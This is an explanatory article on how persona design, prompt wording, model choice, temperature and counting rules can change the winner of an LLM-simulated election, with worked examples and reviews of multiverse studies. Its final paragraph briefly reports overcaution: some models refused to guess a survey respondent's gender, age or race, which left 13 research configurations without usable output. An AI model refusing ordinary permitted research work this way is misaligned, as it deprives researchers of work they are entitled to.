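# How prompt, persona, model and sampling choices change the winner of a simulated election

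## What a simulated election is and what must be decided to run one

A simulated election is a vote count produced by asking a language model to vote as each of many described people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continue a text with probable words. A model will name a candidate if it is given, for example, a description of a 52-year-old warehouse supervisor and a question about her vote. The answers for a few thousand descriptions that together resemble a country's adult population add up to something that looks like an election result. Whoever runs the simulation must write the descriptions, word the question, pick the model and choose the counting rule, and any of these decisions can change the total.

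The method comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) started from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a US survey that records voters' traits, opinions and reported votes. They turned each respondent's answers into a short first-person description and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". They called the result a silicon sample, a set of model-generated answers meant to stand in for a sample of human respondents.

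They had a statistical reason for going through real respondents. How common a vote V is in a population depends on how likely each kind of person is to cast it, and on how common each kind of person is. With B for a person's background, and summing over all backgrounds:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Used alone, GPT-3 supplies both parts, and its P(B) reflects the people who write on the internet. Argyle and colleagues therefore took P(B) from the ANES and used the model only for P(V | B), the link from background to vote. This works only if the model gets that link right for many different groups, a property they called algorithmic fidelity. For US politics, they judged it good enough to try out hypotheses on GPT-3 before paying for human respondents. Later evidence is less settled. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results, and *The conditional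 superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) still reports clear gaps between human samples and silicon ones from GPT 5.4, a much later OpenAI model.

### Forecasting a vote and replacing one

People run simulated elections for two different purposes, one of which is forecasting. Once the real election takes place, the certified result shows how far off the simulation was. Researchers can also run a backtest, in which they simulate a past election and compare the simulation with the certified result. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, did this for six South Korean elections between 2017 and 2025.

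The other purpose is to stand in for a vote or consultation that nobody holds. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies software agents that each represent one citizen. Voters normally have to choose between candidates who each offer a whole bundle of proposals. An agent trained on a citizen's stated preferences could give a view on each proposal separately, and far more often than most citizens would want to vote. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, note that real citizens' panels are expensive, so a policymaker might be tempted to have simulated citizens debate a policy and inspect the outcome. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, tried a much more limited use, in which a model helps to moderate and summarise online consultations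 among people.

A simulation that replaces a vote has no certified result to be checked against. If a city council simulates a consultation instead of holding it, nobody learns what the residents would have said. Partial checks exist. Gudiño-Rosero trained models on some of Brazilian volunteers' choices among 67 policy proposals, then tested them on other choices by the same volunteers. Jang and colleagues could compare their simulated debates with a real panel that South Korea had convened in 2017 on two nuclear reactors. But both checks required asking real people, which a replacement doesn't do.

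### Drawing and describing one voter

In an invented race for governor, Ruth Calder, of a centre-left party, faces Paul Novak, a conservative. The first simulated voter begins as a row of traits: woman, 52, vocational training, warehouse supervisor, town of 40,000, politically moderate. Whoever runs the simulation draws these rows from a census or a survey so that the set resembles the electorate.

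The choice of data source shapes the simulated electorate before any model answers a question. Kang drew age, sex, province, education and marital status from 794,342 Korean census records, but ideology had to come from elsewhere, and the two obvious surveys give different distributions. Respondents to the Korean General Social Survey must place themselves on a five-point scale with no "don't know" option, which produces roughly a third each of conservatives, moderates and progressives. Gallup Korea's long-term figures are 26% conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive if "don't know" answers are counted as moderate. Among Kang's 5,000 simulated voters, the first survey would give about 1,650 moderates and the second 2,400. Kang used Gallup's figures, which was a reasonable choice.

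Sources often give only separate totals, such as the number of women and the number of conservatives, but not the number of conservative women. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimated such combinations for each US state by iterative proportional fitting. This method starts with a rough table, scales its rows to match one set of known totals, scales its columns to match the other, and repeats until both fit closely enough.

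Researchers must also decide which traits to include. Argyle and colleagues used up to ten, among them ideology and party identification. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026), which simulates the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, also uses ten but deliberately leaves out political stances. Its traits include municipality size, household income and interest in politics. A description that includes a party almost states the vote, so leaving the party out means the model has to infer the vote from whatever associations its training text contained about, for example, warehouse supervisors in small towns.

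The row next becomes a persona, the description of one simulated voter that goes to the model. A template can supply a fixed phrase for each trait, or a model can write a short life story around the traits. Argyle and colleagues used a template and kept close to the survey's wording. Zhang and colleagues tried both a plain list of traits and a generated biography, and chose the list partly because a biography may add facts that are not in the data. Researchers also add sentences of their own. Kang described how moderates vote by writing in their personas that they have voted for both camps before and judge candidates on personal quality, economic record and scandals.

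### Asking for the vote

A complete prompt for the invented supervisor might read:

> You are a 52-year-old woman in a town of 40,000 people. You trained as a mechanic, work as a warehouse supervisor and call yourself a moderate. Ruth Calder (centre-left) wants to raise the minimum wage. Paul Novak (conservative) wants to cut the fuel tax. It is election day. Do you vote for Calder, vote for Novak, or stay at home? Give one answer.

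The sentences on wages and fuel tax are context, which is the information about candidates and issues that goes into the prompt beside the persona. Someone had to choose those two issues over crime or schools and shorten each programme to half a line. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, had a model summarise the agendas and biographies of US candidates from the website Ballotpedia. They compared two models and kept the one whose summaries they found more balanced. Their simulation therefore depended on a choice of model for both the voters and the candidate information the voters were given.

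The question itself involves several more decisions. One is the order of the candidates, and here Calder comes before Novak. Another is whether to offer staying at home as an option, as this question does. Yu and colleagues offered "No Preference" beside the two parties, then excluded those answers from the count. Neruda and colleagues asked for the probability of turnout separately from the choice of party. Jang and colleagues asked for a choice between two policy positions, shown in random order, with no neutral answer. In *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of seven US swing states, Zhou, Xu and colleagues combined not voting and voting for someone else into one option.

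Researchers can ask the model for the vote alone or, as Kang did, for two or three sentences of reasoning as well. In one version of their procedure, Yu and colleagues first asked the model how liberal or conservative the persona was, added the answer to the persona, and then asked about the vote. Researchers must also choose a language; Neruda and colleagues ran everything in Czech.

The researcher must next choose a model, including its size and exact version, and set the temperature, which controls how far the model departs from its most probable answer. At 0, the supervisor should give the same answer nearly every time. At higher settings, she may pick Calder in one run and Novak in the next, so the researcher must also decide how many runs to do. Neruda and colleagues used 0 and Kang used 0.5, and neither setting is unusual.

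### Reading and counting the answer

If the model replies "Calder", the standard procedure, described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), is to count that reply as one draw from the range of answers that people like this supervisor would give.

Some replies are harder to interpret. Kang's program matched garbled names to the closest candidate name and recorded whatever remained unreadable as an abstention. In the part of their study where GPT-3 wrote out its answers, Argyle and colleagues treated any answer not on the list as missing data. The two rules have much the same effect on vote shares, since Kang leaves abstainers out of the total. Under either rule, a group whose answers often fail to parse counts for less in the result.

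The researcher can also skip the single reply and work with probabilities. Argyle and colleagues read off how much probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate as the next word, pooling variants such as "trump", "donald" and "republican". Neruda and colleagues had their models state the probabilities outright. This opens up two ways of counting. Hard voting gives the whole vote to the likelier candidate, while soft voting splits it in proportion. Neruda and colleagues chose soft voting and multiplied in turnout, so that voter i contributes to party p the weight

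w(i, p) = P(p | i votes) × P(i votes)

and a party's share is the sum of its weights divided by the sum of all parties' weights. If the supervisor has a 60% chance of voting and, should she vote, a 55% chance of choosing Calder, she adds 0.33 of a vote to Calder and 0.27 to Novak.

The counting rule can decide a race by itself. In a race between Calder and Novak with five voters, all certain to turn out, three voters might have a 55% chance of choosing Calder and the other two a 10% chance. Calder wins by three votes to two under hard voting, but Novak wins under soft voting, with 3.15 votes (63%) to Calder's 1.85. Real simulations add further rules, such as giving extra weight to groups that the sample missed or counting by state instead of nationally.

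### Configurations and winner flips

A configuration is one complete set of choices, covering personas, prompt, model, temperature, number of runs and counting rule. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) sorts the choices behind silicon samples into seven groups and acknowledges that the list is incomplete. Even ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 configurations.

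Many of those configurations would be hard to justify. A defensible configuration is one that a competent researcher could justify before seeing the result. The timing matters because reasons are easy to find afterwards and rerunning an election costs very little. Kang puts the computing cost of one election with 5,000 voters at about 25 cents. The obvious response is multiverse analysis, which means running all defensible configurations, or a sample of them, and reporting the whole spread of results.

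A winner flip is a change of configuration that changes which candidate or party comes first. The five voters above produced one, since the personas, the model and the probabilities all stayed the same and only the counting rule changed. Flips are easy to confuse with other kinds of instability. Here are three invented cases, each with 1,000 simulated voters, in which someone rewords the prompt and runs the election again:

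| What the new wording does | Answers that change | Calder's share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 voters move to Novak, 100 move to Calder | 200 | 52% before, 52% after | Calder both times |
| 80 voters move to Novak | 80 | 60% before, 52% after | Calder both times |
| 30 voters move to Novak | 30 | 52% before, 49% after | Calder, then Novak |

The winner flips in the case with the fewest changed answers. Measuring changes in individual answers, vote shares or the winner may therefore reveal little about the other two. Zhang and colleagues scored *ElectionSim* on all three, comparing its results with the answers of individual ANES respondents and with each state's vote shares, and calculating the proportion of states with the right winner.

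How easily the winner changes also depends heavily on how close the race is. Among the elections that Kang simulated, the real margin between the top two candidates was 17.1 percentage points in the 2017 presidential race and 0.73 points in 2022. Moving one voter in 200 from the first candidate to the second shrinks the margin by a full point, which would have overturned the 2022 result but left a 16.1-point lead in 2017.

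## Why more voters and repeated runs do not settle a close result

At the price Kang reports, simulating an electorate of 100,000 costs five dollars, so it is affordable to follow up a close result by adding personas or running each one several times. This reduces random error but not errors that push many voters in the same direction, and in a close race such an error can easily determine the winner.

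### A shift that many voters share

Suppose that among real voters Ruth Calder would beat Paul Novak by 52% to 48%. The model underrates her a little with many kinds of voters, and her simulated share comes out 3 points too low. This is a common shift, an error that moves many simulated voters in the same direction and so does not average out. Every point that Calder loses goes to Novak, so each one closes the gap by two. If the leader's share is p, the lead is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and a shift of d against the leader leaves

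new lead = (2p − 1) − 2d

A common shift of d points therefore reverses any lead below 2d. Calder's 4-point lead becomes a 2-point deficit. (If the lost voters move to a third option that stays in the total, such as not voting, the lead shrinks by only d.)

Sampling error is the random error that comes from simulating only N voters. Its typical size, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

and it shrinks as N grows. The common shift has no N in it. This is how often Novak, the wrong winner, comes first in the invented race:

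| Simulated voters | Standard error of Calder's share | Novak wins, no shift | Novak wins, 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 34% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | practically never | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | practically never | practically always |

With the shift in place, extra voters make the wrong answer more certain and make it look more credible. At 100,000 voters, the usual 95% confidence interval for Calder's share runs from about 48.7% to 49.3%, well below the true figure of 52%. Even at 1,000 voters, the interval misses the true figure nearly half the time.

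In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) propose generating fewer answers. They simulate answers to questions that real people have already answered, then look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the confidence intervals still cover the human results often enough. From that number they estimate how many real respondents the model is worth. On 385 US opinion questions, the best of their eight models, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, no model was worth more than about 20.

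A poll of 58 people in an even race has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. The opinion questions did not ask about vote choice, and a model may do better on elections because its training text probably includes published results. Still, 58 is far fewer than 100,000. The method also needs human answers to similar questions, which people who simulate a vote instead of holding one may not have.

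### How many simulated voters are enough

Zhou and colleagues simulated the 2024 election in Pennsylvania with 10, 100, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 voters to test how the size of the electorate affects the results. They ran each size ten times, with new personas every time. The results fluctuated little with 300 or more voters, and they used 1,000 per state for their main forecast.

That is a sensible way to check the number of personas, but it can detect only the error from drawing them, because the ten trials at each size differed only in which personas the researchers drew. If the model had a constant 5-point bias toward one candidate, the results would have become just as stable while still being 5 points off.

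Zhou and colleagues' main forecast picked the winner in six of the seven swing states. In the seventh, Nevada, it had Kamala Harris ahead by 0.17 points, but Donald Trump won. That lead is so small that the simulation is better described as having no result for Nevada, although Zhou and colleagues call the forecast there almost spot on.

Their simulated voters answered in probabilities, so the average is less noisy than it would be with single votes. A construction worker in Pennsylvania gave Trump 65% and Harris 30%, a 35-point lead for Trump, while a woman working in finance gave Harris a 40-point lead. If individual leads typically differ from the average by about 35 points, the standard error of a state's lead with 1,000 voters is 1.1 points, more than six times the lead in Nevada. A new draw of 1,000 personas there would have been almost as likely to put Trump ahead as Harris.

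On the same assumption, about 170,000 voters would be needed to make a lead of 0.17 points twice its standard error. With that many voters, we could tell which candidate comes first in that one configuration, but a common shift of 0.09 points would still be enough to reverse the order.

### What temperature does to the count

Repeated runs deal with a different source of randomness, the variation in a single persona's answers that temperature controls.

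Before a model produces a word, it computes a score for every candidate word. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities. When only two answers are possible, all that matters is the difference between their scores. Call this difference g, the model's preference for Calder, with negative values meaning a preference for Novak. Then

P(Calder) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

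If g is 0, each candidate has a 50% chance at any temperature T. Otherwise, as T approaches 0, the leading candidate's probability approaches 100%, however small the preference. As T rises, both candidates' probabilities move towards 50%.

Temperature can therefore change the total as well as the noise around it. Imagine an electorate in which 60% of personas lean slightly to Calder (g = 0.2) and 40% lean strongly to Novak (g = −2):

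| Temperature | Chance of a Calder vote, weak Calder leaners | Chance of a Calder vote, strong Novak leaners | Calder's total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 2% | 37% |
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 42% |

With the same personas, question and model, Calder wins by 60 to 40 at a temperature near 0 and loses by about 38 to 62 at a temperature of 1. The winner changes at about 0.12. Between 0.5 and 1 her share moves by only about a point, so a researcher who compared just those two settings would conclude that temperature hardly matters.

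Repeating the runs does not settle which of these two results is right, because the researcher still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose every persona votes many times at temperature 1. If each persona's majority answer becomes its vote (hard voting, in the terms used earlier), the weak Calder leaners all vote for Calder, since 55% is a majority, and she again wins by 60 to 40. If the researcher instead averages each persona's answers (soft voting), each weak Calder leaner gives her 0.55 of a vote, each strong Novak leaner gives her 0.12, and she loses by 38 to 62.

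With five runs per persona, the majority rule gives Calder only about 36%, because a persona that chooses her 55% of the time will often choose her in fewer than three of the five runs. She reaches a tie at roughly a hundred runs per persona. A researcher who uses the majority rule could therefore change the winner just by running more repetitions.

### Majority or average

The right rule depends on what the 55% means. If it means that 55 in 100 such people vote for Calder, the majority rule wrongly counts the other 45 for her too. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, give a similar case in which a real group splits 60 to 40 and every simulated member has a 60% chance of voting Democratic. Averaging reproduces the split, while majority voting produces a unanimous group, an error of 40 points.

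The case for the majority rule is that a real voter casts one whole ballot. If each persona stands for one person with a settled choice, and the model gets that choice right in most runs, then repetition should clear away the occasional slips. Qi and colleagues work out this ideal case too. If the runs err independently, each with a probability of at most δ, and δ is below one half, then the majority of K runs is wrong with a probability of at most

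exp(−2K(½ − δ)²)

With a 20% error rate and 25 runs, this is about 1%. The argument holds only if errors are independent across runs. If something in a persona makes the model misread it in one run, the model will probably misread it in the next run too.

Qi and colleagues also prove that if several simulations each put a group's vote share within ε of the truth, any weighted average of them is also within ε, because its error is the weighted average of their errors. Majority voting has no such guarantee, because a small change in one voter's probabilities can carry them across 50% and switch their whole vote. But averaging does not correct an error that all the runs share, so if every run puts Calder 3 points too low, the average will too.

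### What five runs changed

Qi and colleagues then measured how much repetition helps. They simulated every respondent in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES surveys who reported voting for one of the two main presidential candidates and had complete data. There were 3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 such people, respectively. Each persona listed race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party identification. The researchers generated five votes per persona with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7.

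Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents, depending on the election, compared with 84% to 90% for Llama. Using the majority vote from five runs instead of the vote from a single run raised Llama's accuracy on individual votes by at most about one percentage point and barely changed Claude's.

Increasing the number of runs from one to five left the errors within groups almost unchanged. The largest gender error changed by at most 0.1 points for Claude and 0.7 for Llama, and the largest error for any racial group did not change significantly in any election. With five runs, Claude still underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 points in 2012, 9.4 in 2016 and 10.6 in 2020, and overestimated it among women by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5 points in the same years.

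The effect on the winner depends on whether the group errors cancel. In 2016 Claude's errors for men and women nearly cancelled, and the overall Democratic share in a single run was off by only 0.1 points. In 2020 it was off by 3.1 points, enough to reverse a lead of up to 6.2 points if the error runs against the leader. Llama's 2012 electorate leaned 8.3 points too far towards the Republican, Mitt Romney, which could overturn a lead of more than 16 points. Five or fifty runs would give roughly the same errors, measured more precisely.

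The choice between majority and average also made little difference. For Claude, the two rules differed by at most 1.5 points for any group. For Llama, the largest group errors changed by at most 1.4 points, in no consistent direction.

The temperature formula explains this. For a persona to give the same answer in all five runs 99% of the time at temperature 0.7, its preference g must be at least about 4.3 in either direction. In the invented electorate, only about 8% of the weak Calder leaners would give the same answer in all five runs at that temperature. Temperature and counting rules decide elections when many personas are close to indifferent, and hardly any of Claude's personas were.

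Real people with the same background differ far more than a model's repeated answers for one persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports a test in which GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions three times for each of 1,000 personas based on European Social Survey respondents. The variation between runs equalled only 12% of the human variation that the persona did not explain. Repeated runs therefore do not capture the differences between people who share a job, age and schooling but vote differently. This also weakens the case for averaging repeated answers, since the average will not show how divided such people are.

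Qi and colleagues' comparison does not cover probabilities that a model states in numbers. The Pennsylvania construction worker's 65% is much closer to 50% than the near-certainty that Claude's repeated votes imply. If many personas have figures like that, hard and soft voting could give very different totals. Neruda and colleagues chose soft voting to cope with noise in individual answers. It can do that, but a bias shared by all the stated probabilities remains in the total.

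### Tests of temperature and reasoning effort

Most simulation studies have not varied temperature. The 2025 review *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* found three studies that reported using different temperatures and only a few others that mentioned the setting.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) is the early test closest to an election. It had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both long since superseded, vote as 180 Zurich students on how to spend 60,000 francs on 24 city projects, at temperatures from 0 to 2. At low temperatures, the simulated students kept choosing the same projects. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made GPT-4 Turbo's individual ballots much more varied, but the agreement between its overall ranking and the human one fell only from 0.39 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. LLaMA-2's ranking showed almost no agreement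 with the human one at any temperature. These contests had many winners, so a project could move several places in the ranking without changing the set of winners.

Later studies outside politics confirm that temperature can shift an average. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model chose between brands of nappies in simulated purchases. Temperatures below 1 gave the leading brand too large a share of the counted choices, and temperatures above 1 brought the brands' shares closer together. At a temperature of 1, counting choices and averaging the model's probabilities gave nearly the same mean over 1,000 runs, but the counts varied much more. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated laboratory experiments on business decisions, found that higher temperatures spread out answers that otherwise clustered on a few options.

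Two studies found that changing the temperature had almost no effect. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the averages and spreads of simulated survey scores were highly stable across three temperatures. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) lowered the temperature to 0.2 and found no significant change in how often simulated preferences departed from real ones. They departed in 41% of tasks at that setting, and in 91% with a different type of persona.

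These results are consistent with the nappy experiment. Changing the temperature has little effect when a model strongly prefers one answer. Even when the model has no strong preference, some changes in temperature make little difference, such as from 0.5 to 1 in the invented electorate.

Two researchers who both report "temperature 1" may have used different sampling procedures, because many systems also exclude unlikely words before the draw. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, had to switch off the default settings released with several open-weight models to remove these cut-offs.

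Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee an identical rerun. Yang and colleagues saw GPT-4's votes vary at 0, and Zhou and colleagues cite later work that found the same instability in other tasks. If these changes are independent across thousands of voters, they mostly cancel out. An unannounced update to the model under the same name is a bigger worry, because it can shift many votes in the same direction.

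Some newer models do not let researchers set a temperature, including OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*. Users can often set the reasoning effort instead, meaning how much working-out the model does before it answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared minimal with high effort in six models on psychological questionnaires. Scores moved by 0.37 standard deviations on average in GPT-5.4 and by 0.31 in Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 0.09 between identical reruns. The other four models moved by 0.17 or less. More reasoning brought the answers closer to human ones in three models and further away in the other three. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports a Pew Research Center finding that low, medium and high effort matched real people's answers about equally often. However, two equally accurate settings can still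 err towards different candidates.

On current evidence, sampling settings probably matter less than how the researcher describes the voters. Repeating the runs barely changed the gender errors that Qi and colleagues measured, whereas leaving gender out of the personas cut the largest error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. But none of the temperature tests described here ran a two-candidate election at several settings and compared the winners, though Cummins includes temperature in a larger grid of factors that covers vote choice.

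A fair comparison would set the effect of each choice against sampling error. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines a ratio that does this for simulated survey experiments:

R = (spread of results between settings) / (typical standard error)

The study calculates this ratio, R, separately for models, for temperatures and for combinations of the two. An R above 1 means the choice of setting moves the result more than sampling error does. Simulated elections could use the same ratio, but adding voters shrinks the standard error and so raises R. The comparison therefore has to use electorates of the same size.

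Reasoning effort looks like the more serious gap. In an even two-way race, the standard deviation of a single vote is 50 points. If high effort shifted votes in one direction by a tenth as many standard deviations as it shifted Claude Opus 4.7's questionnaire scores, a candidate's share would change by about 1.5 points, enough to reverse a 3-point lead.

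## Studies that run every combination of settings

Several research groups have run large experiments that test every combination of settings, because the effect of one setting can depend on another. For example, a new wording may change no votes with one model and many with another. Experiments that vary one setting at a time, as most of the temperature tests did, cannot detect these interactions.

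### How a multiverse analysis works

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes multiverse analysis in four steps. The researcher lists the decisions that could have gone differently, finds legitimate alternatives for each, drops combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis for every combination that remains. In a simulated election, the researcher would drop, for example, a temperature of 0.5 with a model that has no temperature setting.

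Ten two-way choices allow 1,024 configurations, and running them all would cost about $256 at Kang's price of 25 cents per election. If a bigger grid or a more expensive model makes this unaffordable, the researcher can run a random sample of configurations instead. A sample shows the overall spread of results well enough but can miss rare ones. If Novak wins in only 1% of configurations, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of his wins.

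The researcher then plots the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. This plot is called a specification curve. If the marks for one model cluster at the low end and those for another at the high end, the choice of model has a large effect on the result.

These methods come from the analysis of ordinary data. In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer proposed a forerunner to show how far an estimate moves when the analyst changes the control variables. Steegen and colleagues introduced the name "multiverse" in 2016. According to *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, this first multiverse re-examined a study of women's fertility, relationship status and political attitudes, using between 120 and 210 combinations of analysis choices. Steegen and colleagues took the alternatives from the original researchers'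 other publications, which showed what choices the same people could realistically have made. Simonsohn and colleagues described the specification curve in 2020 and applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names do more damage than those with masculine names. They found that the claim did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis.

A study with simulated respondents has more that can vary than a survey of people, because each new prompt or model produces new answers, while every new analysis of a survey starts from the same ones. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 configurations of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number seen beforehand. Depending on the configuration, the models' estimates moved away from the number, were unaffected by it, or moved towards it more strongly than people's estimates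 usually do.

### Dividing the variation among the choices

Once the results are in, the researcher can work out how much each choice contributed to the spread. The usual measure is eta squared, written η², which is the proportion of the variation in results that goes with one choice:

η² = (variation between the averages for each option) / (total variation)

"Variation" here means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. Suppose someone runs the race between Calder and Novak with two models and two wordings, and gets these shares for Calder:

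| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| Model B | 51% | 45% | 48% |
| Average | 53% | 49% | 51% |

The four results lie 4, 2, 0 and 6 points from the overall average of 51%. Squaring and adding these distances gives a total variation of 56. Replacing each result with the average for its model puts all four numbers 3 points from 51%. The squares of those distances add up to 36, so η² for the model is 36/56, or 0.64. The same calculation for wording gives 16/56, or 0.29. The remaining 0.07 comes from the combination of the two, because the new wording lowers Calder's result by 2 points with Model A but by 6 points with Model B.

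Novak wins only when Model B is used with wording 2. A researcher who started with Model A and wording 1 and changed one setting at a time would see Calder win every time, and would conclude that neither the model nor the wording affects who wins. Real grids can behave the same way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed international survey data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways. Some estimates of the effect were positive and others negative, but no single choice fully separated the two.

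η² takes no account of who wins. Add 10 points to all four of Calder's shares and every value of η² stays the same, but she now wins everywhere. A choice with a high η² may never change the winner, and one with a low η² may decide a close race.

The values also depend on which options the researcher included. Adding a third, very odd wording to the grid would probably raise the share for wording. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) raises a similar problem with prompt comparisons, which can only find the best of a limited set of variations that reflect the researcher's own intuitions.

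The proportion of configurations that a candidate wins also cannot be read as her probability of winning. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this mistake as the "illusion of probability". Calder wins three of the four configurations above, or 75%. If the researcher adds a Model C that behaves exactly like Model B, Calder wins four of six, or 67%, even though Model C adds no information about the voters. Treating each configuration as a possible answer avoids the problem, provided that every configuration is defensible.

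People can disagree about which settings to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two specification curve analyses of the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team found only a small association. Another team objected to some of the first team's choices, ran its own analysis, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. A grid can also exaggerate the uncertainty by mixing different questions. For example, simulating the votes of all adults should give different results from simulating only the votes of likely voters, and that difference is weak evidence about whether the simulation is reliable.

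### How well the simulated answers match people's

Cummins used a grid of settings to measure how closely silicon samples match the people they stand in for. The first study used data from 85 people in a large psychology dataset who had completed two questionnaires. One has six statements about whether people generally get what they deserve. In the other, people rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

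Nine models, the newest from August 2025, answered as each of these people. Five ran at four temperatures each, and the other four, which were reasoning models, ran at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 28 settings. Cummins combined these with three amounts of personal information (none, age and gender only, or an extensive description) and three ways of asking (all questions in one prompt, one questionnaire per prompt, or one question per prompt), which gave 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

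Cummins scored the configurations on three kinds of fit:

- **Ranking people.** This is the correlation between people's real and simulated scores, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order. It ran from −0.24 to 0.40 on the questionnaire about deserving and from −0.29 to 0.22 on gut feelings.
- **Reproducing the spread of answers.** On the questionnaire about deserving, the simulated scores were on average 19% of the scale's length away from the human ones. Random halves of the human sample typically differed by 5%. For gut feelings, the figures were 7% and 3%.
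- **Linking the two questionnaires.** Among the 85 people, the two scores had a correlation of 0.26. The configurations gave anything from −0.40 to 0.78, with an average of 0.21.

Small changes in settings had large effects. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with extensive descriptions and one question per prompt, produced a correlation of 0.24 between the questionnaires, closer to the human figure than any other configuration. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

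No configuration was best on every measure, and doing well on one was a poor predictor of doing well on the others. Configurations that ranked people better on the questionnaire about deserving tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the link between the two questionnaires. How well a configuration reproduced the spread of answers on one questionnaire was not significantly related to how well it did so on the other.

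The amount of personal information mattered most. Cummins tested three factors separately and reported F statistics, which can be converted into η², the share of variation a factor accounts for. The amount of information accounts for 37% of the variation in how well configurations ranked people on the questionnaire about deserving, 34% in how well they matched its spread, 11% for ranking people on gut feelings and 8% for the link between the questionnaires. Whether the model was a reasoning model accounts for 12% and 8% of the variation in how well configurations matched the two spreads. The way of asking clearly affected only one measure, accounting for 7% of its variation.

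These figures probably understate the effect of the model, because the test grouped nine models into just two types. The test also left out temperature. More information was not always better. Extensive descriptions improved the ranking of people, but the seven configurations that did best on the link between the questionnaires included no more than age and gender.

The human correlation comes from only 85 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45, so a configuration that gives 0.10 may well be right. When Cummins used a random half of the people to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.26 for the simulated samples. But the small sample cannot explain results as far apart as −0.40 and 0.78, because every configuration simulated the same 85 people. Random sampling of answers does not explain them either, because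 the 31 usable configurations at a temperature of 0 covered the same range.

### Argyle and colleagues' test in 66 configurations

The second study, by Cummins, is closer to elections. It repeats a test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict each of eleven survey items from a person's other answers, to see whether the model could reproduce the links between them. The items included gender, church attendance, party identification and the 2016 vote. Cummins ran the test for 500 ANES respondents in 66 configurations, using four newer models, several temperatures or effort levels, three persona formats and two amounts of information.

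To compute the score, Cummins first calculated Cramér's V for every pair of items in both the human and the simulated data. Cramér's V measures how strongly two items are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Cummins then correlated the human values with the simulated ones. A high correlation means that pairs of items strongly associated among people also tend to be strongly associated in the simulation.

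The original GPT-3 sample scored 0.72 on this measure. Cummins's configurations scored between 0.23 and 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The highest score came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, with a narrative profile of each person and the full set of answers. Llama 3.3 had the lowest, at a temperature of 0, with an interview format and without most of the political answers. A researcher who ran only one of these configurations could have called silicon samples a success or a failure, depending on which one it was.

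The ten best configurations give some idea of which settings mattered for this task, though Cummins did not calculate how much of the variation each setting explained. Six of the ten used the narrative profile, compared with a third of the full grid. Five used the full information and five the reduced version, so the extra political answers were not essential for this task.

The range from 0.23 to 0.84 covers only 53 configurations. The other 13 produced too little usable output, because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. When Cummins dropped those three items, all 66 configurations gave a result and the range widened to 0.01 to 0.86. Linde and colleagues argue that a multiverse analysis should report failed configurations, which published studies often leave out.

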